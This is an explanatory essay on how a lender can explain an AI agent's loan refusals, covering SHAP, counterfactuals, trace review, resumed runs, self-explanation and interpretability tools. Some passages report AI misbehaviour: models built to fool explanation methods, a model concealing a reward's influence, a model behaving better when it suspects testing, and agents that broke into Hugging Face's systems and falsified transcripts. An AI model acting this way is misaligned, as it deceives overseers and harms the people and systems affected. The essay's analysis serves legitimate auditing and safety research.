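The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to the inputs of a model under the name SHAP. The share of input i is

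φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where F is the set of all inputs and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. For an agent, v(S) is the refusal probability when the file contains only the inputs in S. The formula imagines adding the inputs one by one, in every possible order, and averages how much the probability rises when i arrives.

Suppose the lender has measured these invented probabilities:

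| Facts in the file | Refusal probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Debt figure only | 0.50 |
| Job history only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.70 |

If the debt figure is added first, it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.50, a rise of 0.30. If it is added after the job history, it raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.70, a rise of 0.40. Its share is the average of the two, 0.35. For job history the two rises are 0.10 and 0.20, so its share is 0.15. The shares add up to 0.50, the difference in probability between a file with both facts and a file with neither.

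Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that express an output as a sum of shares, only the one based on Shapley values meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, an absent input must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. They also showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values with a particular choice of weights.

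A calculation that takes less computing removes one fact at a time from the full file. It assigns 0.40 to debt and 0.20 to job history. The sum, 0.60, counts the extra effect of the two facts reinforcing each other twice, because removing either fact removes that effect.

All these numbers depend on what "removing" a fact means. SHAP usually fills the gap with values from other people's data. Leaving the line blank is riskier with an agent, which may suspect that the applicant is hiding something or look the figure up. This may be why the agent refuses 30% of the time without a debt figure but refused 3 times in 20 after the lender halved the debt. The difference may also be due to chance, since the Wilson interval for 3 in 20 runs from 5% to 36%.

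### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed telling people which different values would have produced a different result, with everything else constant. The method looks for the changed file x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), with d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

The first term pushes the output f(x′) towards the desired result y′, and λ sets how strictly it does so. The second term keeps the changed file close to the original. MADₖ measures how much item k typically varies between people, so a change of €1,000 counts for less in an item that varies widely. This distance favours changing only a few items, which makes the result easier to explain.

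For an agent, f(x′) becomes the refusal probability and y′ becomes a target that someone has to choose, such as 0.30. The search also becomes slower, because the lender has to try different input values. The original method follows the model's slope towards the target, but an agent that calls tools has no slope to follow.

A counterfactual can reveal discrimination but can't rule it out. The 2017 paper describes a small network trained to predict law students' grades from race, earlier grades and entrance scores. Some counterfactuals for black students changed their race, which proved that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that changes only an applicant's debt doesn't prove that their postcode was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to get a different result.

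A change in probability also supports a limited conclusion about the actual refusal. If the agent ran 100 times on the original file, then again with the same random draws but no debt figure, refusals would fall from about 70 to about 30, so at least 40 of the original 70 would become approvals. If the deciding run was typical, there is at least a 57% chance (40/70) that it would have ended in approval without the debt figure. This estimate no longer applies if the run's trace contains something unusual, such as a false figure.

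### How many runs an explanation takes

To detect a change in the refusal probability from p₁ to p₂, the lender needs about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each version of the file, where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The constants correspond to a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real change of this size 80% of the time.

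| Change in refusal probability | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 70% to 30% | 24 |
| 70% to 50% | 93 |
| 70% to 60% | 356 |

A lender can afford to test whether a single input has a large effect. If debt does, 24 runs of the original file and 24 without the debt give the lender a fair chance of confirming it. A full Shapley calculation with ten inputs covers 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, which at 24 runs each requires 24,576 runs for one applicant. Chaduvula and colleagues paid $11.36 to run an agent on 50 airline service tasks, about 23 cents each. At that price, the full calculation would cost roughly $5,600.

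Even then, 24 runs per version leave a margin of error of about ±0.18 on each share in the example with two facts. Debt's 0.35 is clearly above zero, but job history's 0.15 is within the margin, so the lender couldn't honestly list job history as a contributing factor on this evidence.

In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) studied how Shapley values behave when a language model's output varies. If the software queries the model again each time a subset of inputs appears in the formula, the results for that subset may differ, and the shares may no longer add up to the total. Storing one result per subset and reusing it makes the shares add up again and reduces the number of queries. But they warn that users may then think the model varies less than it does.

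In the loan example, storing a single run per version gives about a 20% chance that debt gets all the blame and job history none, and about an 8% chance of the reverse. The shares add up exactly in both cases. Storing the refusal rate from many runs is better because the shares still add up and most of the noise is removed.

Naudot and colleagues also tested a shortcut that varies only a few neighbouring inputs at a time. For ten inputs in groups of three, it needs at most 64 versions instead of 1,024, but it no longer guarantees that the shares add up or that equal contributors get equal shares. In their test, GPT-4.1 mini named a likely disease from lists of four to ten symptoms. The shortcut's results were closer to those of the full calculation than the results of removing one symptom at a time. The test used single questions to a model without tools, and its score measured how similar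 two answers were in meaning. A lender explaining a loan decision should count approvals and refusals instead, because otherwise a change in the letter's wording could be mistaken for an effect of the applicant's debt.

### Explanations that change, and methods that disagree

By 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues had found that tiny changes to an input could considerably alter some methods' explanations while the model's prediction stayed the same. Chaduvula and colleagues measured this again in 2026 with two programs that sorted job adverts into IT and other work. They compared each program's ranking of important features before and after small changes to the data, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. The simpler program scored 0.86. The other, a small neural network, scored 0.61. An agent is far more complicated than either, and its rankings would also shift by chance from one batch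 of runs to the next.

Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had come across such disagreements. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal that differed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusal. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. Disagreement was greater on a credit dataset with 20 inputs than on a criminal justice dataset with seven. It was greater still on news texts, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top words. On images, however, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

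When practitioners in one study saw conflicting explanations, 86% of their responses relied on a rule of thumb, such as a favourite method, or admitted having no way to decide between them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree more. That could make explanations easier to use, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, and a lender that rents its model can't retrain it for this purpose.

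Some of the disagreement is harmless. In the loan example, 0.40 and 0.35 are both correct figures for debt, because the first measures the effect of removing only the debt and the second averages the effect over two situations. The disagreement becomes a problem when a lender writes in a letter that "debt was the most important factor" without saying which calculation it used.

### Models built to deceive the tests

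Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that both methods test a model on altered copies that often look unlike any real person. They trained a detector to tell real cases from altered ones and built a program that treated the two differently:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise.

On German credit data, the discriminatory rule f decided by gender alone, while the harmless rule ψ used the loan rate as a percentage of income. LIME ranked the loan rate as the most important factor for 91% of the people tested, and SHAP did so for 85%. The program built to deceive LIME still made the same decision as f in every case, and the one built to deceive SHAP did so in 80% of cases. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence and uses these attacks as its point of comparison.

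A lender could produce a similar effect in an agent by adding one sentence to its instructions, such as an order to judge incomplete files on debt alone. An examiner with the full prompt would notice that sentence. But the agent may also react to gaps in a file when nobody intends to deceive. The lender can reduce this risk by giving each altered file a realistic debt figure and adjusting the repayments on the bank statements to match.

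### What an attribution can't tell the applicant

Paying off some debt won't necessarily help an applicant who reads that debt contributed 0.35 to the refusal, although the applicant will probably conclude that it would. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this conclusion doesn't follow from any method that is both complete and linear. Complete means that the shares add up. Linear means that if a model adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP meets both conditions.

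The proof shows that for any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant's case, a moderately flexible model can have both at once. Two agents might each give debt a share of 0.35, although a small repayment would lower the refusal probability with one agent and raise it with the other. Someone who sees only the share can't tell the two apart. For any test based on the share,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

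where sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour in question when it is present, and specificity the worst-case chance of correctly reporting its absence. Guessing does equally well.

A worst case can be contrived, so the researchers also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested how well explanation methods could predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP's results were close to random guessing in almost all tests. LIME and other methods that use only the immediate neighbourhood of an input sometimes did much better on tables of data, but were also close to guessing on images.

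The theorem applies to what people infer from the shares about untested changes, not to the four probabilities in the loan example, which the lender measured directly. For example, the agent might treat all debts above €10,000 alike, so that paying off €5,000 of the €18,000 would make no difference.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. In one example with ten inputs, it took about 20,000 queries to find out reliably whether small changes affected the output, even assuming the output couldn't change too steeply. For an agent, each query would be a batch of runs. A narrower question, such as whether a debt of €13,000 would make a large difference, needs only two versions of the file, and the answer would be more useful to the applicant than a list of shares.

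### A lender that chooses its own explanation

A lender that refuses a loan benefits from giving an explanation the applicant can't contest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this incentive makes explanations produced after a decision unsuitable for disputes. They say a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so the lender can choose among many defensible explanations without lying.

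Researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant in the German credit data. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another, even where both models had reached the same decision. The explanation also depends on the comparison group. In a simple constructed example, comparing a person with their own group instead of the whole population moved almost all the responsibility from one input to another.

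With an agent, the lender can also repeat a batch of runs until chance produces a convenient result. It could avoid suspicion of doing this by recording the method, the changes to be tested and the number of runs before it starts.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who may query the system should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example for discrimination. This is good advice for a regulator, but it is less helpful to the applicant, who can't run the agent and still has to decide whether to pay off the debt or wait for a longer job history. Bordt and colleagues also accept that these explanation methods are useful where everyone wants the same thing, as when the lender's own engineers look for errors.

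### Can a simplified explanation be true?

Cardiff University's defence of simplified explanations also draws on the ideal gas law, which ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them. The law explains a gas's behaviour well when these have little effect, and its failures in other conditions don't invalidate those explanations.

This answers the complaint that a simplified account must be false, but not Bordt and colleagues' worry that the lender decides what to leave out. Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, but a lender doesn't have comparable knowledge of when a simplified account of its agent fails. LIME helps somewhat, because one can measure and report how well its formula matches the model on the altered copies. But this measurement is little evidence of how well the formula would match on copies that weren't tested.

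It matters a great deal whether others can check the explanation. "Debt was a major factor" is hard to refute, but an auditor with access to the same version of the agent could test in an afternoon the prediction that "with a debt of €9,000, this agent would refuse the same file in about 15% of runs".

In *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends combining measures of each input's importance with counterfactuals. It also expects organisations to tell the people affected that these tools don't fully explain an opaque model.

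### Steps that happen between the file and the decision

The applicant's form may not mention the €18,000 debt, because the agent found it through the credit search. Changing the form would then leave the debt unchanged, and the lender would wrongly conclude that debt didn't matter. To test whether the debt mattered, the lender has to change the credit search result.

Changing an input can also change what the agent looks up, which can distort the result. Suppose that without a debt figure the agent opens the bank statements and finds a missed rent payment. Some of its refusals would then be based on the missed payment, but the calculation would count them as evidence that debt hardly mattered. The lender can separate the two effects by replaying the recorded run up to the credit search, inserting a different debt figure and letting the agent continue, first with access to the bank statements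 and then without it. Each additional branch needs its own batch of runs.

Shapley values also omit the order of the agent's steps. They average over all the orders in which the facts could be added to the calculation, regardless of the order in which the agent read them. An agent that sees the debt first may plan the rest of its search around it, but no share will reflect this unless the lender also treats the order as an input and varies it.

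Chaduvula and colleagues tried to apply SHAP to whole runs of an airline service agent. A language model first labelled each run for six kinds of fault, such as losing track of a booking's state. The researchers then trained a simple formula to predict success from these labels, and calculated SHAP values for the formula. Keeping to the user's intention ranked as most important. However, the values explain the formula and not the agent, and the researchers call them correlations.

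*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attempts to calculate Shapley-style shares from a single recorded run. Its method works backwards from the result through the recorded steps, using a language model to judge which step led to which. The paper proves that the shares match ordinary Shapley values under standard conditions. This would take far less computation than 24,576 runs, and the shares would describe the run that refused the loan. But the method replaces most of the experiments with a language model's judgement about causes. If that model strongly associates large debts with refusals, it may link the two even where the agent was responding to the postcode.

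## Explaining a decision afterwards from the record or by asking the agent

Experiments with altered files show how an agent tends to decide, but the applicant's refusal came from one run. The lender can search that run's trace for the step that settled the outcome. It can also ask the agent for its reasons or, with the right access, examine the calculations inside the model.

### Reading the trace

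A reviewer can start by comparing what the agent wrote with what it did. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each stated intention to the tool call that followed and to its result. In the loan case, the agent might have written down a debt of €81,000 when the credit search returned €18,000. Or it might have planned to check the applicant's employment and never done so. Either discovery would give the applicant good grounds to contest the refusal, although the agent might have refused the loan even without the error.

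Chaduvula and colleagues used GPT-5 for this, giving it the traces of 50 airline service tasks and 33 web tasks without labels showing which had succeeded. It marked each run for the six kinds of fault that later went into the SHAP calculation. In the airline tasks, the agent had lost track of the state of the task in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. It succeeded in 37.5% of runs with this fault and 73.5% of runs without it. Faulty tool calls, however, were more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), so a visible error in a failed run isn't necessarily what caused the failure.

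The researchers conclude that reading traces, unlike calculating SHAP values, can show what went wrong in a single run. This is an advantage, because a person can open the trace and check each label. But the comparison doesn't show how often the labels are right, since the SHAP values depend on the same labels and the researchers leave checks involving people to future work. The numbers are also small, with only two successful web tasks. The paper reports 22 failed airline tasks, but its percentages fit 19.

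### How often automated reviewers find the right step

Other researchers have measured accuracy directly, using failed runs in which they already knew the earliest step whose error caused the failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several models to name that step. The short runs averaged 9 steps and the long ones 29.

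| Reviewer | Exact step, short runs | Exact step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess in a run of average length | 11% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |

The models did far better than chance but were wrong about half the time on short runs and more often on long ones. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 28 long runs, too few to rank the models reliably on them. Newer models may do better. Many of the runs came from teams of agents, and the reviewers named the right agent 57% to 82% of the time, but that result doesn't help a lender with a single agent.

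*FALAT* (2026) describes a method that searches along the dependencies between steps. The method found the exact step in 46% of automatically generated runs and 29% of hand-crafted ones. Some researchers also accept near misses. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for this task, counts an answer as correct if the step the reviewer names is within a set distance of the true one. With a distance of five steps, *FALAT* reached up to 53% on the hand-crafted runs, but in a run of 29 steps a random guess would come that close about a third of the time.

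When an agent makes a mistake, automated reviewers often blame a later step that relied on it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this "downstream contamination" and proposes passing the blame back to the earlier steps that the later one depended on. If the credit search returned a debt that the applicant had already repaid, a reviewer might blame the step where the agent added up the debts, because the total looks wrong there. The lender would then check the addition, which was correct, instead of the credit search.

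All these tests start from a run that is known to have failed. A refusal may contain no mistake, but a reviewer that has to name a responsible step will probably name one anyway. The lender should therefore treat the reviewer's answer as a suggestion about where to look.

### Resuming the run from a chosen step

An experiment can test such a suggestion. The lender takes the recorded run up to step t, lets the agent continue from there many times and counts the refusals. This estimates

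qₜ = P(refusal | trace up to step t).

The step at which qₜ rises most did most to settle the outcome. Suppose the lender continues the deciding run 50 times from each of four points, with these invented results:

| Point from which the agent continues | Refusals in 50 continuations |
|---|---|
| The file, before the first step | 35 |
| After the agent's plan | 36 |
| After the credit search returned a debt of €18,000 | 38 |
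| After the agent's note that the debt was too high | 49 |

The first three counts are too close to tell apart. The applicant had a real chance of approval until the agent judged the debt too high, when refusal became almost certain. The debt itself may still have mattered before that judgment, because the agent finds the same debt in nearly every run, and the 35 refusals from the starting point already include its effect.

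To find out what caused the refusal, the lender has to change one thing before resuming, such as the debt in the search result. The postcode might also have inclined the agent to refuse, with its note about debt only providing an acceptable reason. To test this, the lender can change the postcode in the file and resume from just before the note. But the old postcode may still affect the result through the plan the agent wrote earlier, so the lender should also repeat the test from the beginning.

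The 200 continuations in the table would cost at most about $45 at the 23 cents per run that Chaduvula and colleagues paid. The lender needs the same materials as for a full replay. If the model's supplier returns only a summary of the chain of thought, the agent continues from that summary instead of the original text, and its decisions may differ for that reason alone.

### Asking the agent why it refused

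Weeks after the refusal, an employee could give the agent its trace and ask why it refused the loan. The answer would be a new piece of text, which the model samples like any other:

answer ∼ π(· | trace, question).

The model retains nothing from the original run, so it has only the information the employee supplies. If the employee supplies only the refusal letter, the model can explain it only as any other reader could.

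With the complete trace, an accurate answer is possible, because the same model processing the same text again repeats almost the same intermediate calculations, and its answer can draw on them. But the model may instead produce the reasons people usually give for refusing a loan, and the employee couldn't tell which it had done from the answer. If the supplier has replaced the model, the new one can only interpret what another model wrote.

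An agent's explanation may also leave out the role of chance. Suppose the probability of refusal at the last step was 0.7 and the software drew "refuse". The same calculations could have led to an approval, but an agent that has to explain the refusal will probably cite the debt and not mention the draw. The lender can test how far the explanation depends on the outcome by changing the refusal to an approval in a copy of the trace and asking the agent why it approved the loan. If the agent gives confident reasons for an approval it never made, its reasons for the refusal deserve little weight.

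Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists an October 2025 study that found some evidence that models can report on their internal states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as finding that models sometimes report a concept that a researcher has inserted into their internal activity. The models were doing more than reading back the prompt, because the researcher inserted the concept directly into that activity. Working out how debt, job history and postcode combined in a refusal would still take much more than naming one inserted concept.

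Other experiments show models leaving out what influenced their answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. This was an omission from the original answer, not a false reply to a later question, but a reviewer who had only the model's words would still have missed the influence. A model could likewise fail to mention that an applicant's postcode influenced its decision.

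A model's internal activity may also contain information that its answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models as the models processed failed runs. With one model, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the responsible step in 48% of short runs, compared with 14% for the best method of asking the model directly. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on runs with the responsible step marked. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that internal activity only weakly separated the responsible steps from others. The two findings are compatible, because even Zheng and colleagues' classifiers found at most 29% of the responsible steps in long runs.

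An agent can give more useful answers about the content of its trace than about its motives. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude Fable 5 judge after each response whether the conversation was potentially harmful. The model flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It was classifying text, so the result doesn't show that it can accurately explain its own responses. A lender could ask its agent whether the payslip contradicts the application form, and check the answer against both documents. If the agent answers that the word "temporary" on the payslip counted against the applicant, the lender can test this by removing the word and resuming the run.

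### Looking inside the model

A language model produces numbers called activations as it processes text. Researchers who can read these activations may find influences that are missing from the trace. They can use an attribution graph to estimate how strongly certain features (patterns in the activations that researchers have linked to concepts) affected a particular output.

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary words. One copy of the model turns an activation h into a description, and another turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards descriptions that make ĥ close to h. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as

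FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E means the average over many texts. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the description was no more useful than always guessing the average. Their systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on that figure. An attribution graph supported this, showing that both figures influenced the answer but the earlier one had more influence. A lending agent might do the same with an applicant's debt. The trace would show a credit search that returned €18,000, and a reviewer would naturally assume that the agent had used this figure, but it might have used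 an estimate it made before the search.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects behaviour. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and converted the edited text back into activity. They then added the difference to the model's own activity, and the model gave odd numbers much more often. A similar edit could in principle test whether an agent's internal response to a postcode affected a refusal.

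However, the descriptions contain many false statements. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the system for Opus 4.6 was right about the text 64% of the time when it described a theme, 28% when it named a person or thing, and 24% when it gave a detail. It might therefore be right that the model was concerned with debt but wrong about the amount. These rates cover only statements about the text the model was reading. Nobody can check statements about the model's reasoning in the same way, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirm them with other methods.

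A good reconstruction score doesn't solve this problem. The experimenters in the post trained two such systems for a small open model, one on normal descriptions and one on deliberately false ones. Their scores were almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.68, although 99.3% of the second system's final statements were inaccurate. Only 7.6% of the normal system's final statements were accurate, down from 21% before the main stage of training. Anthropic used larger models and more training data, so its tools may be more accurate, as the rates for Opus 4.6 suggest.

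Internal methods have also exposed a weakness in experiments like the lender's. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios that tempted it to, but suspected in over 80% of them that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved in up to 9% of cases under some settings. A lending agent that recognises an altered file as a test might likewise treat it more carefully than a real application.

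### How far the researchers trust these tools

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less. Tools that translate models' internal activity into words are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

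A monitor that often makes errors can still be useful if people investigate what it flags. A refusal letter gets no such follow-up investigation, so the reason it gives shouldn't be based on an unconfirmed description of the model's activity.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had given up its ambition to reverse-engineer models in full. Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, the basic units of a network, even in models with trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, explaining a single refusal would require tracing how those neurons interacted over the whole run.

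### What a lender can do without the weights

These internal methods require access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or at least to its activations. The supplier of a closed model has both, while a lender that rents the model normally receives only text. Expert investigators may also have only text to work from. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. As Henry recounts, they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR couldn't question the main model, and neither its report nor OpenAI's mentions anyone examining the model's activations.

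A bank is unlikely to get more help than this over one refused loan unless its contract provides for it. It could instead build its agent on an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and ready-made systems for several open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present another tool, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. They demonstrate it on an open Qwen model and ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

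Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same inputs as the closed one and examining the smaller model's activity. This could point to something in the file, such as the postcode. But the two models may respond to the postcode differently, so the lender couldn't cite the smaller model's activity as the reason for the closed model's refusal. To test whether the postcode affected the refusal, the lender would have to change it and resume the original agent's run.

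For most lenders, resuming the run is therefore the best test available. If halving the debt after the credit search reduced refusals from 38 in 50 runs to 9, the lender could tell the applicant that the agent found a debt of €18,000, judged it too high, and usually approved the loan when resumed from the same point with half that debt. The lender could support all of this without knowing what happened inside the model.

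## Producing a written rationale together with the decision

A lender can afford to resume a run hundreds of times for one disputed refusal, but not for every refusal, and BEUC wants lenders to explain every refusal without being asked. Having the agent write its reasons during the run, as it did for the letter in the loan case, costs much less. A lender can arrange this in several ways, which differ in cost and in how the reasons relate to the decision.

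| Design | Extra model calls per decision |
|---|---|
| Show the chain of thought | None, or one to summarise it |
| Ask for reasons before the decision | None, only more text |
| Ask for reasons after the decision | None, only more text |
| Have a second model write the reasons from the trace | One, or one per step plus a final one |
| Choose reasons from a fixed list and compute the decision from them | One per criterion, replacing the single call for the decision |
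| Compare several models | Three, if three models answer and a fourth combines the answers |

### Showing the chain of thought

In the simplest design, the scaffolding saves the chain of thought, which the model writes anyway. The lender then stores it with the refusal or sends the applicant a summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for developers to log how retrieved information influenced a decision, but a chain of thought can show this influence only as far as the model wrote about it.

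A model doesn't write its chain of thought for the applicant, and may raise a point there and then drop it. Suppose the agent writes that many borrowers in the applicant's postcode default, adds that the lending rules forbid using location, and moves on to the applicant's debt. One reader would conclude that the agent followed the rules, and another that the postcode had already counted against the applicant. A summary would probably omit the passage. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning that disclosing chains of thought can create an illusion of explainability.

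### Reasons before or after the decision

The lender can instead have the agent fill in a form with one field for reasons and one for the decision. The order of the fields matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If the reasons come first, the probability of refusal is

P(refuse | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(refuse | x, r),

where x is everything the agent has read and r stands for each text it might write in the reasons field. Suppose the agent writes about the debt in 60% of runs and then refuses 90% of the time. In the other 40% it writes about the applicant's steady income and then refuses 40% of the time. Overall it refuses in 0.54 + 0.16 = 70% of runs. The reasons help to produce the decision here, because a run that happens to begin with the income is much more likely to end in approval.

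If the decision comes first, the model writes "refuse" with probability P(refuse | x) and then draws its reasons from P(r | x, refuse). Deleting the reasons would not change the decision. They may still be true, since the model may have taken the debt into account before it wrote "refuse". But the model generates them to fit the decision it has already drawn, and if it had drawn "approve", it would have written reasons for an approval. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes such a model as committing to an answer before it has generated the reasoning that would inform it.

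*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested both orders with three small open models in an experiment on affordable housing. The table shows how many of the 360 answers per model and order agreed with the baseline answers.

| Model | Choice first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

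Writing the explanation first changed more answers in every model. Gemma's changed answers all moved towards the same end of the scale, so the effect was systematic and not just noise. A similar shift in a lending agent would raise or lower the refusal rate.

Experiments that edit a model's reasoning confirm that the text can influence what follows. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports the results of interrupting agents partway through their reasoning and inserting a sentence favouring the second most likely action. The insertion always changed the agent's preferred action when that action had initially had a probability below 0.7, and did so in 62.5% of cases when the probability had been 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases.

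A model can settle on a decision before it writes its reasons, even when the reasons come first in the output. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) raises this possibility in its title, and *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports tests in which models often had their answer to knowledge-heavy questions before they reasoned. Conversely, many agents write a chain of thought before they fill in either the decision or the rationale field, so a decision placed before its rationale may still follow a good deal of reasoning.

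Two proposals structure the reasoning that an agent writes before it decides. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), an agent retrieves the rules that apply to an intended action and reasons about whether they permit it before proceeding. For example, before a forecasting agent accesses a shop's sales data, it notes that it will only read the data and that its rules allow this. *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?* (2026) has a model set out the question, the options and the criteria before choosing. A model then turns this structure into a readable answer. In the loan example, the structure would force the agent to consider approval explicitly. However, the readable answer is a second piece of generated text, so the lender should store the structure too.

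When an agent writes its reasons before its decision, the typical failure is that an early sentence determines the outcome. A mistaken remark about the debt, for example, may lead to a refusal that the agent would not otherwise have made. If the decision comes first, the model can end up justifying whichever decision it happened to sample. Putting the decision first has two practical advantages, because it affects the decisions less and lets the software skip the reasons for approvals. A lender can measure the difference between the two orders on its own files with the method of *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), which uses prompts that are identical except for the order of the output.

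For a refusal letter, it seems better for the model to write its reasons before its decision. If the reasons influenced the decision, an analyst can confirm this by editing them and having the model continue from there, which is impossible with reasons written after the decision.

### Asking for an explanation can change the decision

Asking a model to explain its decision can alter that decision even when the explanation comes second, because the model reads the instruction before it decides. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) found a similar effect when models had to write an answer, rather than an explanation, after deciding which of a user's preferences to apply to a request. Their decisions were worse in ten of twelve comparisons than when they only had to decide, mainly because they applied preferences they should have ignored.

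Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, directly tested the effect of asking for explanations. They gave 20 language models pairs of gambles, such as an 80% chance of winning 5,000 against a guaranteed 3,500. One version of the prompt asked only for the choice, another also asked for one brief sentence of explanation, and a third asked for a brief mathematical explanation with the choice. Each model answered 324 questions ten times.

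Asking for an explanation changed the choices of conversational models more than those of models trained for mathematical reasoning. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models toward the gamble with the higher expected payoff, which in the example is the risky one (0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000). Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception and moved away from the higher expected payoff with both kinds of explanation. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed, but Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like the conversational models.

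Ge and colleagues used only three basic gambles and didn't test whether explaining before or after the choice makes a difference. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of asking for an explanation from the effect of the written reasons. It also doesn't show that explanations make decisions worse, since the short ones usually improved them.

The result means that a rationale is part of the lender's decision system. If the agent refuses the loan file in 70% of runs without a reasons field, adding the field may change that rate to 60% or 80%. The lender has to measure the variation with the reasons field in place, and again if it asks for longer reasons.

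### When the action and the reasons come from separate draws

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, studied whether a minority of planted agents could sway a population of honest ones. Twelve copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, repeatedly decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. In one arm, each honest agent's one-sentence rationale went into its partner's memory. The action contradicted the rationale in 27.2% of the honest agents' 92,874 decisions in that arm, compared with 3.3% where agents saw only each other's actions.

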